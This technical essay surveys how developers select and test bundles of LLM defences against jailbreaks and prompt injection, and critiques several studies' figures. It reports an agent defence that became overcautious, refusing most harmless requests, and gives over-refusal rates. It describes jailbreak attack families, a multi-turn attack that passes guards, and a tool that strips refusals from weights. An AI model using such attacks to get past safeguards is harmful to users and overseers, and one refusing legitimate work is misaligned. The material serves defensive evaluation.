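The study tested 27 cases, using seven graphs of 6 to 30 nodes with up to four budgets each. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok received the graph, the costs, and ratings of high, medium or low for each control's effectiveness and for the confidence in that estimate. Malacaria and Zhang converted the ratings into numbers, which they didn't show the models, and computed the selection with the lowest risk. The numbers are assumptions, so this "optimum" is the best selection only if they are right. The study also included three selections for comparison: one made by buying the most effective controls first (a greedy rule), one made by buying the controls that apply to the most steps (a coverage rule), and one that was deliberately poor.

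The models' selections came close to the optimum in $R$ on the smaller graphs but fell clearly short on the larger ones. Malacaria and Zhang also had the same four model families grade all the selections, with names removed, from 1 (very bad) to 6 (excellent). The optimum averaged 4.82, and the models' selections averaged between 4.29 (Claude) and 4.63 (Gemini). The coverage rule averaged 3.91, the greedy rule 3.55 and the poor selection 1.76.

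These grades, which suggest that models choose nearly as well as an optimiser, are less reliable than the computed risks. Claude's selections were the closest to the optimum in risk but got the lowest grades of the four. The correlation between grade and risk should be negative, because a lower risk deserves a higher grade, but it weakened from −0.87 on the smallest graph to −0.27 on the largest.

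The graders were also easily misled by a false label. When Malacaria and Zhang labelled the poor selection "optimal defender", its average grade rose from 1.76 to 3.44. In a version of the test that asked for numerical scores and didn't mention risk reduction, the mislabelled selection averaged 5.30, while the real optimum averaged 4.74 without a label. A recommender that asks a second model to approve a bundle labelled "recommended" may likewise get an inflated grade.

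The graders relied heavily on the graph. When they saw neither the graph nor the names of the controls, they scored the greedy rule higher than the optimum (5.42 against 4.31). A summary of red-team results like Enkrypt AI's also doesn't show how text moves through the application, so a model working from it might make similar mistakes, although this experiment tested grading, not selection.

Some disagreements could come from gaps in the graph. In the numerical version, the graders favoured Gemini's selection against payment-card theft because it prioritised point-to-point encryption. This control is widely recognised as strong against that threat, but it was not the best way to cover the attack paths in the study's graph. The graph may have left out something that matters in real shops, and the study can't establish whether the graders or the graph was right.

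Malacaria and Zhang also asked each model to write a program that computes the optimum, and tested the programs on 36 generated graphs with up to 90 nodes. Gemini's program ran out of time on seven graphs and ChatGPT's on one, but every run that finished found the optimum. A developer who has figures for each control should therefore probably use a program to select them. These figures are harder to get for LLM defences. The formula also multiplies the effects of controls as if they were independent, which would overstate the protection from two guards that catch the same attacks.

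### When a table is enough

A table is good enough when the finding is a missing control with an obvious fix. If strangers can list an agent's tools without logging in, the developer should require a login, and can check the fix with a few requests. The login is little inconvenience to legitimate users, and attackers can't get around it by rewording a prompt. The same holds for removing a password from a system prompt or taking away a tool that the application doesn't need.

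The developer needs to measure defences that judge text, because a category doesn't show how many attacks they will catch or how many legitimate requests they will block. Maiorano's filter blocked every jailbreak in one set and a fifth of those in another. The developer also needs to measure if they have set limits, such as a false-positive rate below 2%, because neither vendor's recommendations include figures to compare with those limits.

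Even then, a table or a language model can shorten the list of defences to test. Cutting ten defences to four reduces the number of on/off bundles from 1,024 to 16, and the time for the invented test from 26 days to about 10 hours. The shorter list may leave out the best defence. A developer can reduce this risk by requiring at least two candidates per finding that act at different points on the request's path, such as an injection detector that reads attachments and a rule that limits what the email tool can do.

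## Selecting a bundle stage by stage from measured combinations

A developer with a short list of defences still has to find out how they perform together. Luo and Han measured this with their CASCADE framework, starting with 19 attacks and 15 defences and ending with three recommended bundles. Two of the defences can check either inputs or outputs, so there are 17 on-or-off choices and $2^{17}$ = 131,072 possible bundles, even ignoring order. Luo and Han ran attacks against 41 configurations.

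The researchers chose a few attacks to represent the rest and dropped defences that lowered answer quality too much. Within each stage, they measured how well the remaining defences stopped attacks. They then combined the preferred ones across stages.

### Choosing the attacks

Luo and Han sort the attacks into five families. In the first, the attacker optimises a string on a model whose internals are visible and reuses it on the target. The next three use fixed templates, which dictate the style of the reply in one family, give the model a persona in another, and disguise the request in the third (for example as a programming task). In the fifth, a second language model writes the prompts.

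They ran every attack on six undefended models, using 100 harmful goals from a public dataset, JBB-Behaviors. A goal counts as achieved if any attempt at it succeeds. Attacks in the same family get the same number of attempts per goal: 5 for style and persona templates, 15 for optimised strings, 36 for disguises and 80 for prompts written by a model. Otherwise, an attack could score higher than others in its family only because it had more attempts. Repeating the plain harmful request to Vicuna, an older open model with weak safety training, achieved 58% of the goals within 5 attempts and 98% within 80. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions drawn from attack success rates rest on comparisons of unlike things.

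Luo and Han kept five attacks. Two use optimised strings and complement each other, because one achieved 100% of goals on Llama 3.1 and 2% on Llama 2, while the other achieved 30% and 97%. The other three are a style template, a disguise and an attack written by a model. Luo and Han dropped the persona family because it did worse than the plain request on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They attribute this to safety training against well-known personas.

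### Dropping defences that cost too much quality

Luo and Han measured answer quality before running any attacks on the defences, using AlpacaEval's win rate on 805 ordinary instructions. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on training models from preferences, explains that the correction for reply length comes from a regression that estimates what the win rate would have been if both replies had been equally long.

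The test covered three stages (input guards, input modification and output guards) on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Within each stage, Luo and Han ranked single defences, pairs and larger combinations separately, and kept the best four of each size. They dropped OpenAI's moderation tool, for example, after it lowered the score by 16.6% as an output guard.

They considered a fixed limit instead, such as a 10% loss, but found it hard to justify because AlpacaEval scores are relative to a reference model. Testing quality first also saves requests, since the quality test takes 805 per configuration and model, while the five attacks take up to 15,100.

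The drawback of ranking combinations is that whether one survives depends on the others it is ranked against. As output guards, Llama Guard and GuardReasoner together caused an 8.8% loss and ranked last of six pairs, so Luo and Han dropped the pair without testing it against attacks. Adding WildGuard raised the loss to 8.9%, but that trio survived because there were only four trios, and it ended up in the security bundle. A sequence of two input modifications also survived despite a 13.9% loss, which a 10% limit would have ruled out.

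### Attacking the survivors

Luo and Han attacked the remaining 33 configurations on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, which takes up to about a million attempts. Attacking all 131,072 bundles the same way would take up to 4 billion.

Luo and Han used the results to pick seven configurations: three sets of input guards, two input modifications and two sets of output guards. These can form 16 two-stage and 12 three-stage bundles. They again kept the four two-stage and four three-stage bundles with the best answer quality, and attacked those.

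The final figures therefore come from running each complete bundle, which is a strength. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a bundle of seven defences, and it wrongly refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts. An estimate based on the defences' separate results was 60%.

### The three recommendations

| | Security bundle | Utility bundle | Efficiency bundle |
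| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input guards | PromptGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard | PromptGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard | PromptGuard, WildGuard |
| Input modification | Self-reminder | – | – |
| Output guards | Llama Guard, WildGuard, GuardReasoner | Llama Guard, WildGuard | – |
| Relative risk reduction | 97.4% | 94.6% | 86.7% |
| Change in AlpacaEval score | −9.2% | −7.8% | −9.6% |
| Size of the guard models (parameters) | 43.1 billion | 35.1 billion | 7.1 billion |
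| Added latency | +2.16 s | +0.48 s | −0.02 s |

The self-reminder is a safety instruction added to the prompt and needs no separate model. OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, accounts for nearly half the size of the security bundle. Luo and Han measured latency with Llama 3.1 8B as the target model. The efficiency bundle can be slightly faster than no defences because requests that an input guard blocks never reach the target model.

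Luo and Han calculate the relative risk reduction for each of the five attacks on each of the two target models, then average the results.

The security bundle leaves about half as many successful attacks as the utility bundle, although the figures of 97.4% and 94.6% are close. Averaged over the five attacks and two models, the published success rates are 95.9% with no defences, 5.3% with the utility bundle and 2.5% with the security bundle. Nearly all of the improvement is on the disguise attack, which achieved 20% of its goals on Vicuna and 16% on GPT-3.5 against the utility bundle, but 5% and 6% against the security bundle. The security bundle did slightly worse on the attack written by a model, which succeeded 5% and 7% of the time, compared with 4% on both models for the utility bundle.

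The efficiency bundle leaves an average ASR of 12.5%, almost all of it from the same model-written attack, which still succeeded on 43% of goals on Vicuna and 57% on GPT-3.5. A developer who expects attackers to use language models should probably not rely on this bundle.

Some of these differences are within the noise. PromptGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard on their own reduced two of the attacks to zero, but the same attacks achieved 1% to 3% of their goals against the utility bundle, which adds two output guards. Adding guards that only block can't let more attacks through, so something else must have varied between the runs. If those successes are errors, the utility bundle's average attack success rate is 4.4%, and the security bundle's is a little over half of that.

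### How a one-second limit changes the choice

CASCADE doesn't fully automate the last step. Luo and Han look among the bundles with high risk reduction for one that preserves quality well, but they don't define "high" or "well". A developer can get the same three recommendations by setting explicit limits. Among the configurations that Luo and Han attacked, the security bundle reduces risk the most of those that lower the AlpacaEval score by at most 10%. If the developer also allows at most one second of added latency, the utility bundle reduces risk the most. With a limit of 10 billion parameters instead of the latency limit, the efficiency bundle does.

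The one-second result depends heavily on the quality limit. Luo and Han also tested the security bundle without GuardReasoner, but didn't recommend it. This version reduces risk by 96.7% and adds no latency (−0.03 s), but lowers quality by 10.2%, just over the 10% limit. At an 11% limit, it would beat the utility bundle. With no quality limit, the best bundle under one second is a larger one that reduces risk by 97.9%, more than the security bundle does. It adds only 0.09 seconds of latency but lowers quality by 14.9%.

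A difference of 0.2 points is a weak reason to reject a bundle. Removing GuardReasoner raised the measured quality loss from 9.2% to 10.2%, although a guard that only blocks should not improve the replies. Luo and Han used settings meant to make the replies repeatable, but Alotaibi and Ahmed found that 6.3% of replies changed when they reran identical prompts with such settings. Differences of about a point may therefore be due to chance, and the security and utility bundles are only 1.4 points apart. A developer with a one-second limit should test both the utility bundle and the security bundle without GuardReasoner on their own application.

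### The transfer test

Luo and Han then tried the three recommendations on two small, more recent models, GPT-5.4-mini and gemini-3.1-flash-lite. They used the same five attacks with 200 goals from another dataset, HarmBench. Only 13.5% of these goals overlap with the original ones. They also counted how many of 250 safe prompts from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) each bundle rejected. These prompts are designed to resemble unsafe requests.

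| Target model and bundle | Relative risk reduction | Mean residual ASR | Change in AlpacaEval score | False-positive rate on XSTest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini, security | 100.0% | 0.0% | +1.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, utility | 92.3% | 0.3% | −1.9% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, efficiency | 90.4% | 4.4% | −6.3% | 1.2% |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite, security | 96.3% | 3.3% | −0.5% | 8.0% |
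| gemini-3.1-flash-lite, utility | 96.1% | 3.8% | −2.5% | 7.2% |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite, efficiency | 84.8% | 14.2% | −10.1% | 1.2% |

All three bundles still stopped most attacks, which is good evidence that they weren't just tuned to two old models. The differences between the bundles carried over less well. On gemini-3.1-flash-lite, the security and utility bundles nearly tied, and the disguise attack succeeded more often against the security bundle (16.5%) than against the utility bundle (13.0%).

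The utility bundle also lost its quality advantage on both newer models, where the security bundle had the higher AlpacaEval score. Its remaining advantages are mainly a shorter delay and a smaller memory requirement. Luo and Han suggest that the self-reminder may have led GPT-5.4-mini to write clearer replies, though on the three older models the self-reminder alone had lowered the score by 6.7%.

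On GPT-5.4-mini, the utility and efficiency bundles have similar relative figures (92.3% and 90.4%), although the efficiency bundle's mean residual ASR is about 15 times as high. One optimised string achieved only 4 of the 200 goals with no defences and 1 with the utility bundle. That single goal counts as a 25% failure on that attack and lowers the utility bundle's average by 5 points.

Luo and Han tested no other bundles on the newer models, because they had no comparable cross-stage bundles as baselines. The transfer test therefore can't show whether running the whole CASCADE procedure on GPT-5.4-mini would lead to the same recommended bundles.

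### Two measures of the cost to users

The efficiency bundle wrongly rejected only 3 of the 250 XSTest prompts on each model, while the other two rejected 18 to 20. But it also had the largest fall in AlpacaEval score, so a developer who used only one of these benchmarks would rank it either best or worst of the three, depending on which one they chose.

AlpacaEval and XSTest can give conflicting results because they use different prompts. The efficiency bundle contains only input guards, so its loss on AlpacaEval presumably comes from wrongly blocking ordinary instructions. WildGuard is the likely cause, since PromptGuard alone lowered the score by only 0.8%. In the other two bundles, WildGuard is an output guard, so it can check the reply as well as the prompt. On another set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, Wang and colleagues found that WildGuard wrongly blocked over 10% as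 an input guard and under 5% as an output guard. The reason WildGuard did so well on XSTest is less clear. All three bundles include PromptGuard, so the extra rejections by the security and utility bundles probably come mostly from gpt-oss-safeguard and the output guards.

Luo and Han describe the rejected XSTest prompts as extreme cases, such as a question about a fictional character's credit card details. They argue that such rejections don't reduce perceived quality, citing the high AlpacaEval scores. But AlpacaEval consists of general instructions, so a good score is weak evidence of perceived quality for users who often ask borderline questions.

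### Different models for attacks and quality

In the main experiments, no target model was tested for both attack success and answer quality across the full set of configurations. The 97.4% attack figure comes from Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and the −9.2% quality figure comes from Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Luo and Han wanted popular, newer models for measuring quality. For attacks, they chose models that are often successfully attacked, because defences are hard to compare when nearly every attack fails without them. Vicuna and GPT-3.5 were also cheaper to test. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna as their main target for a similar reason.

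This probably has little effect on the figures for input guards that read only the prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that three such defences had identical block rates on two target models. The self-reminder's figures depend more on the target model, because it works by changing how that model behaves. It cut the success rate of one optimised string from 94% to 3% on GPT-3.5, but only from 93% to 59% on Vicuna.

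The evaluation leaves out the most capable commercial models. In pilot runs, their built-in protections stopped almost all the attacks, which left little for a bundle to improve. Luo and Han add that providers may apply stricter filters to accounts that repeatedly break their rules, so results could change from one run to the next, and that full tests would be expensive.

### Attacks chosen without defences in place

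Luo and Han selected the five attacks based on results against undefended models, so they may have dropped an attack that is mediocre in general but very good at getting past a particular guard. They acknowledge this, but worry that choosing attacks to beat specific defences would look like cherry-picking.

How good a defence looks can depend on which attacks it is tested against. The perplexity filter reduced risk by 19.2% on average, but nearly all of that came from one unreadable optimised string, whose success rate it cut from over 90% to 1% or 2%. It did almost nothing against the other four attacks. If Luo and Han had kept only the other optimised string, the filter would have appeared useless, and if they had added a second unreadable one, it might have appeared twice as good. Alotaibi and Ahmed found an even sharper contrast with a similar filter, which blocked every prompt containing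 one optimised string and none of 100 fluent attack prompts.

The judge adds some uncertainty too. Luo and Han checked four automated judges against their own labels and chose the most accurate, which matched those labels on 90% of sampled outputs from defended models and 82% from undefended ones. They deliberately included many doubtful cases, so the judge's overall error rate is probably lower than these figures suggest.

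### Bundles that the procedure never tries

Choosing the best configurations within each stage finds the best bundle only if the stages don't affect each other. Luo and Han note that the stages may interact, because an input modification can change what the output guard later receives. They accepted this risk to keep the number of tests manageable, and suggest optimising all the stages jointly if there is enough computing power.

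Even without any interaction between stages, the procedure can miss useful bundles. If a developer will accept at most a 5% fall in AlpacaEval score, none of the three recommendations qualifies, but two single defences do. Llama Guard alone as an output guard reduces risk by 67.0% with a 4.1% loss in score, and PromptGuard alone reduces risk by 54.0% with a 0.8% loss.

Luo and Han never tested PromptGuard followed by Llama Guard, because neither was a preferred configuration on its own. Both defences only block, so the pair should lower the score by no more than about 4.9%. An attack must get past both, so the pair should do at least as well on each attack as the better of the two. Taking the lower published success rate for each attack on each model gives an estimated average risk reduction of about 77%, 10 points better than Llama Guard alone. The pair has 8.1 billion parameters in total.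 The estimate needs testing, which would require the developer to run one more configuration.

### One message at a time

All 19 attacks are direct and use a single message, and the attacker sees only the model's replies. Luo and Han chose this setting because attacks that work under these restrictions also work when the attacker has more freedom. But a defence bundle that stops single-message attacks may fail when an attacker spreads a harmful request over a conversation.

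Wang and colleagues tested one multi-turn attack on Llama 3 8B in which language models plan the conversation and adapt it to the replies. The attack achieved 91% of its goals with no guard, and between 91% and 96% with PromptGuard, WildGuard, Llama Guard or GuardReasoner in place. Wang and colleagues tested the guards one at a time, and Luo and Han used newer versions of some of them, so the recommended bundles might do better. But each guard let through at least 95% of the attacks, so there is little reason to expect that combining them would be enough.

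## Searching configurations with an optimiser

Luo and Han's stage-by-stage procedure left out promising bundles such as PromptGuard followed by Llama Guard. An optimiser can avoid such gaps by searching over complete configurations (a bundle with all its settings), so it can test any combination the developer allows. The developer supplies the list of settings and a test that scores one configuration, and the optimiser chooses which ones to test.

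### Grid search and model-guided search

Grid search tests every combination of settings. It produces a full table that other people can check, but each added setting multiplies the number of combinations.

In a model-guided search, the program tests a few configurations and fits a statistical model to the results. It uses the model to pick promising untested configurations, tests one or more of them, refits the model and repeats until the budget runs out. The method works only if similar configurations tend to get similar results.

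Bayesian optimisation is a search guided by a model that predicts each untested configuration's score and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The model is usually a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty is lower for configurations similar to those already tested. An acquisition function combines the prediction and the uncertainty into one number, and the program next tests the configuration with the highest number.

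A common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a configuration would beat the best result so far, counting any result that doesn't beat it as zero. Suppose the best tested configuration scores 60. The model predicts 62 for one untested configuration, with a standard deviation of 1, and 58 for another, with a standard deviation of 10. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected improvement is 2.0 for the first and 3.1 for the second. The program therefore tests the second, which has a 58% chance of scoring below 60 but might score far above it.

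### Comparing Pareto fronts by volume

With several objectives, the program can measure a Pareto front by its hypervolume, since there is no single best score to improve on. The developer sets a reference point, the worst acceptable value on each measure. The hypervolume is the volume of the region between this point and the front. This region contains every acceptable outcome that some tested configuration equals or beats.

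With two measures, this volume is an area. In an invented example, bundle A has 97% of attacks blocked and 90% of sessions completed, B has 94% and 96%, and C has 85% and 99%. With a reference point of 80% on both measures, A covers 17 × 10 = 170 units. B is 6 points higher than A on sessions, so it adds 14 × 6 = 84. C is 3 points higher than B on sessions, so it adds 5 × 3 = 15, for a total of 269.

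Bundle D (98% and 90%) would add 10 units, and a bundle at 90% and 97% would add 5. A bundle at 93% and 95% would add nothing, because B beats it on both measures. If the developer raised the minimum for sessions to 90%, D would add nothing either, but the bundle at 90% and 97% would still add 5. The reference point affects which new bundles look valuable. Unlike in a weighted sum, the units of measurement don't matter, because switching from seconds to milliseconds multiplies every volume by 1,000.

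A search for a Pareto front can use expected hypervolume improvement as its acquisition function and test the configuration with the largest expected gain in hypervolume.

### A search over 48 configurations

Abdulkadir ran both a grid search and a model-guided search over the same defences for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The system prompt could include any combination of four safety snippets, two against jailbreaks and two against requests for malware. A filter could replace the reply with a stock refusal, using a classifier that reads the prompt and reply together and estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful. The filter had three modes (none, mild and strict), so there were $2^4\times 3=48$ configurations.

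The grid search tested each configuration on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 benign prompts. The same classifier then judged whether the final replies were harmful. The score to minimise was

$$0.4\,\text{ASR}_{\text{malware}}+0.4\,\text{ASR}_{\text{jailbreak}}+0.1\,H+0.1\,L$$

where $H$ is the share of benign prompts whose replies the classifier flagged as harmful, and $L$ is the average latency.

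For the model-guided search, Abdulkadir used Optuna, an off-the-shelf optimisation library. Optuna ran 24 trials with 10 prompts from each dataset, and Abdulkadir then retested the best five configurations on all 50. Abdulkadir claims the search found configurations as good as the best in the grid, with about a tenth of the evaluations and an eighth of the time. Attackers use Optuna too. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests defences against Heretic, an Optuna-based tool that edits a model's weights to remove its refusals.

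### Checking the filter and the judge

The names of the filter modes are misleading, because the strict filter blocks less than the mild one. The mild filter replaces a reply when the estimated probability of harm is at least 0.5, while the strict filter does so only when it is at least 0.8. Averages over 15 of the 16 snippet combinations show the difference.

| Filter | Malware ASR | Jailbreak ASR | Benign prompts flagged |
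| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 98% | 40% |
| Mild (0.5) | 44% | 90% | 22% |
| Strict (0.8) | 47% | 92% | 28% |

Abdulkadir reports that the strict filter cut the malware ASR from 48% to 38%, but this result comes from the configuration with no snippets, where the strict filter did unusually well. The mild filter got 44% there, a difference of three prompts out of 50. The mild filter should do at least as well as the strict one on identical replies, but the model generated new replies for each configuration, with some randomness.

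The classifier judged about 90% of the jailbreaks successful even with the mild filter on, although the filter relies on the same classifier. The mild filter replaces every reply that the classifier rates at 0.5 or more, so the classifier should find little harm in what remains. Using one classifier as both filter and judge should therefore make the filter look more effective than it is.

The most likely explanation is that the classifier reacts to the prompt as well as the reply, and flags a jailbreak prompt even when a refusal follows it. Abdulkadir doesn't discuss this, but the full table supports it. With the mild filter, the jailbreak ASR was exactly 90% for 14 of the 16 snippet combinations and 88% for the other two, while the malware ASR ranged from 38% to 48%. If the filter had replaced nearly every jailbreak reply with the same refusal, the classifier would have classified nearly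 the same 50 exchanges each time and flagged about the same 45.

In that case the real jailbreak ASR with the mild filter could be close to zero, and no defence could have brought the measured rate much below 90%. Abdulkadir concludes that simple prompts and a general-purpose classifier are not enough to protect the model fully. The experiment is weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may be true. Before running a search, a developer can check for this problem by giving the judge each attack prompt followed by a fixed refusal and counting every reported success as an error.

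Abdulkadir treats the benign measure as a proxy for over-refusal, but it counts replies flagged as harmful, not refusals. Without a filter, the classifier flagged 40% of the benign exchanges. If the judge used the same 0.5 threshold (the paper doesn't give one), the mild filter would have replaced roughly that share of benign replies with refusals. The fall from 40% to 22% could therefore come from an application that refuses about four in ten legitimate requests, yet it improves the score, which doesn't penalise refusals.

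The snippets are also less useful than the paper suggests. One of its main findings is that snippets and filtering together give better results on benign prompts than filtering alone. With the strict filter, the flagged share was 32% without snippets and averaged 28% with them, but with the mild filter it was 22% without them and averaged 23% with them. With no filter, the malware ASR was 48% without snippets and averaged 50% with them.

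Latency can also mislead an optimiser. The filter added about 0.1 seconds to replies that took 7 to 9 seconds, but the snippets made a larger difference. Without a filter, replies averaged 8.6 seconds with no snippets and 7.2 seconds with one pair of snippets. Adding text to the prompt shouldn't make the model faster, so the replies were probably shorter. A search that rewards low latency may therefore select for short replies, which Pfister and colleagues treat as a possible sign of lower quality.

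### What Optuna saved

The grid search needed 48 × 150 = 7,200 replies. Optuna's 24 trials needed 720, and retesting the best five configurations needed 750. The total of 1,470 is about a fifth of the grid search's, so the claim of a tenth seems to leave out the retest.

Most of the saving came from using fewer prompts. Optuna tried half the configurations on a fifth of the prompts. A grid search with 10 prompts per dataset, followed by the same retest, would have taken 2,190 replies, so the optimiser saved about a third of those.

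Abdulkadir also didn't compare Optuna with random choice. Picking 24 of the 48 configurations at random would include the best one half the time, and at least one of the best five about 97.5% of the time. Abdulkadir reports that the retested configurations "closely match or slightly improve on" the best in the grid. The grid already contained all 48, so any improvement must come from variation between runs.

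With 10 prompts per dataset, one changed verdict on a malware request moves the ASR by 10 points and the score by 0.04 (if the rates enter the score unscaled). In the full table, six of the leading configurations score between 0.540 and 0.546, excluding latency. The short trials can't reliably separate them, and the one with the lowest score probably benefited from luck.

Abdulkadir acknowledges the wide confidence intervals and the problem of using the classifier as both filter and judge. Other stated limitations include testing only in English, on single messages and on two types of harm. The classifier was not specialised for malware or jailbreaks, and the search space was small.

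The filter acts only after the model has replied, so its three modes don't need separate runs. The developer could have saved time more simply by generating replies once for each of the 16 snippet combinations, storing the classifier's probabilities, and using them to work out the results for all three modes. This takes 2,400 replies, keeps all 50 prompts, and prevents random variation from making the strict filter look stronger than the mild one. The same method works for any guard that only blocks, and for any number of thresholds.

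### Searching with four objectives

Barker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Faster, Cheaper, Better*, provide better evidence that the guidance itself helps, although they weren't choosing defences. They tuned applications that answer questions by retrieving passages from documents and giving them to a language model. The search covered seven settings:

- the language model (four options) and the model that matches questions to passages (two options)
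- the length of the passages, the number retrieved and the overlap between neighbouring ones
- the minimum relevance score for a passage
- the temperature, which controls how random the replies are

The four objectives were cost, latency, "safety" and "alignment". Safety here means that the retrieved passages support the claims in the reply, so it doesn't measure resistance to attacks. Alignment means helpfulness. An automated judge scores both from 0 to 100.

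Each search tested 50 configurations. The first 20 came from a Sobol sequence, which spreads points evenly over the search space. The program chose the other 30 using a version of expected hypervolume improvement that allows for noisy measurements. Barker and colleagues compared this method with uniform random sampling, with Sobol sampling for all 50, and with Bayesian optimisation that ignores noise. The reference point for hypervolume was $2,000 per million questions, 20 seconds per question, and 50 for both safety and alignment.

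They repeated the comparison with five random seeds on two tasks. The financial task had 30 questions for the search and 20 held back for testing, and the medical task had 43 of each. On both tasks, the two Bayesian methods produced clearly larger hypervolumes than the two sampling methods, and the Bayesian method that allows for noise did best. The Bayesian methods pulled ahead after the 20th configuration, when the acquisition function began choosing which configurations to try, which suggests that its choices were responsible for the gain.

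The results on the financial task show the trade-offs that the search found.

| Configuration optimised for | Safety | Alignment | Cost per million questions | Latency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | 98.1 | 61.3 | $585 | 12.4 s |
| Alignment | 87.8 | 62.0 | $410 | 11.7 s |
| Cost | 81.6 | 56.8 | $91 | 12.8 s |
| Latency | 80.1 | 54.8 | $145 | 7.3 s |

Barker and colleagues conclude that large savings in cost and latency are possible with minimal loss of safety and alignment. I don't think this table supports the claim about safety. The cheapest configuration costs 84% less than the safest, but its safety score is 16.5 points lower. If the score is roughly the percentage of claims that the passages support, unsupported claims rise from about 2% to 18%.

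Longer passages tended to improve safety and alignment on both tasks, but no configuration was optimal for both. The most helpful configuration used Llama 3.1 8B on the financial task and GPT-4o-mini on the medical one. The cheapest used Llama 3.2 3B with passages of up to 512 tokens on the financial task, and Llama 3.1 8B with passages of up to 256 tokens on the medical one. Defence bundles may behave differently, but a developer who copies another application's optimised settings should expect to tune them again.

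### Searching over the wording of a defence

Barker and colleagues left the wording of the system prompt out of their search, although they note that wording strongly affects the replies. Wording is harder to search because there is no fixed list of options and no obvious way to measure how similar two prompts are. Researchers therefore often use a language model to read the results of earlier prompts and write the next one.

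Jawad and colleagues' second procedure makes up to two rewrites of a guard model's prompt per round. One starts from a prompt that meets the limit on missed attacks, and is meant to let through benign requests that the prompt wrongly blocks. The other starts from a prompt that exceeds the limit, and is meant to catch attacks that the prompt misses. The rewriting model sees examples only from a training set. The program checks each new prompt on separate data and returns only limited information about the result, so that the search can't gradually fit the prompt to that data.

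With GPT-4o-mini as the guard for indirect injections and a 20% limit on missed attacks, the resulting prompt missed 11% of attacks and passed 86% of benign requests. An unoptimised prompt missed 60% and passed 90%. Three general-purpose prompt optimisers, which maximise average performance with no limit on missed attacks, produced prompts that missed 19% to 37% and passed 80% to 90%.

Zhang and Yang (2025) searched for attacks as well as defences in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*. In their simulations, one agent holds a person's private information and another tries to obtain it through conversation. A language model alternately rewrites the attacker's instructions to increase leakage and the defender's instructions to reduce it. They measure "leak velocity", which is 100% if everything leaks in the defender's first action, 0% if nothing leaks, and lower the later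 a leak occurs.

On the five scenarios used in the search, the original attacks and defence gave a leak velocity of 3.4%. Searching for attacks raised it to 76.0%, and then searching for a defence lowered it to 2.5%. A second attack search raised it to 42.2%, and a second defence search lowered it to 7.1%. Further searching found no stronger attacks.

Zhang and Yang also asked a language model to write a comprehensive defence without search. It scored 1.4% against the original attacks, which looks better than 7.1%, but a search for attacks on this defence raised the figure to 46.3%.

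The final defence also worked on 100 other scenarios, where the leak velocity was 4.9% against the strongest adapted attacks, compared with 32.4% for the defence from the first round. It worked less well with other defending models, and was little or no better than the earlier defence on three of the five that Zhang and Yang tried.

The search's objective counted only leaks, and the agent became less helpful as a result. In harmless conversations, the share of helpful actions fell from 93.4% with the original instructions to 31.2% with the final ones. Zhang and Yang fixed this by adding a one-sentence instruction to handle messages unrelated to sensitive information promptly and helpfully. The share rose to 96.2%, and the leak velocity under attack was 5.2%. A recommender that tracked only leaks would have proposed the unhelpful version. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), which revises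 an agent's set of defences over repeated rounds, measures how many ordinary tasks the agent completes both with and without attacks.

### When a search is worth its cost

A grid search is usually better for a short list, because the full table makes errors like those in Abdulkadir's study easier to find. With ten on/off defences, the invented test takes about 26 days on the full grid and about 31 hours on 50 bundles chosen by a model-guided search.

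Each test takes more computation when the attacks need many attempts. With Luo and Han's five attacks, testing 50 configurations on one target model would take up to 755,000 attempts, only about a fifth more than the 41 configurations they attacked would take. But Luo and Han had 17 on/off choices and Barker and colleagues had seven settings, so 50 tests may not be enough to find a good configuration. A developer could improve the odds by including Luo and Han's three recommended bundles among the first configurations tested.

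The developer can also save money by first measuring the objectives that are cheap to evaluate. Barker and colleagues found safety and alignment much more expensive to evaluate than cost and latency, and suggest not measuring every objective at every step. A developer with a one-second latency limit could time each bundle on a few dozen ordinary requests, then run attacks only on the bundles that meet the limit.

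Searching over wording makes sense when a defence depends on its instructions and attackers can keep trying new approaches. In Zhang and Yang's set-up, one search for a defence takes 300 simulated conversations, and one round of attack searches over the five scenarios takes 2,000. The attack searches are still needed, because without them the defence that leaked 46.3% would have appeared to leak 1.4%.

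## How defences in a bundle overlap and interfere

A developer has to test whole bundles because the success rates of single defences don't determine the success rate of the bundle. Two guards that each stop 70% of attacks may together stop anywhere from 70%, if they catch the same attacks, to 100%, if each catches everything the other misses. A defence that rewrites text can also make the next defence that processes it more or less effective.

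### Rules for combining verdicts

When several guards check the same request, the application needs a rule for combining their results into one decision. The any-rule blocks the request if at least one guard flags it, while the all-rule blocks it only if every guard flags it. Luo and Han use the any-rule for their sets of guards.

The developer can also choose the rule from data. Suppose a keyword filter and a guard model check the same attacks and legitimate requests, with these invented results.

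| Flagged by | Share of attacks | Share of legitimate requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 10% | 90% |
| Filter only | 15% | 7% |
| Guard model only | 25% | 2% |
| Both | 50% | 1% |

The any-rule stops 90% of attacks and blocks 10% of legitimate requests. The all-rule stops 50% and blocks 1%. If the developer wants to maximise the developer utility $V=(1-\lambda)Q+\lambda R$, and each session is a single request, each row of the table is a separate decision. Blocking a row adds its share of attacks to $Q$ and takes its share of legitimate requests from $R$, so it pays when

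$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{share of attacks}>\lambda\times\text{share of legitimate requests}$$

At $\lambda=0.5$, this holds for all three flagged rows, so the any-rule is best. At $\lambda=0.75$, the share of attacks must be more than three times the share of legitimate requests. The "filter only" row fails (15% against 3 × 7% = 21%), so the best rule uses only the guard model. At $\lambda=0.95$, the factor is 19 and only the last row passes, so the all-rule is best.

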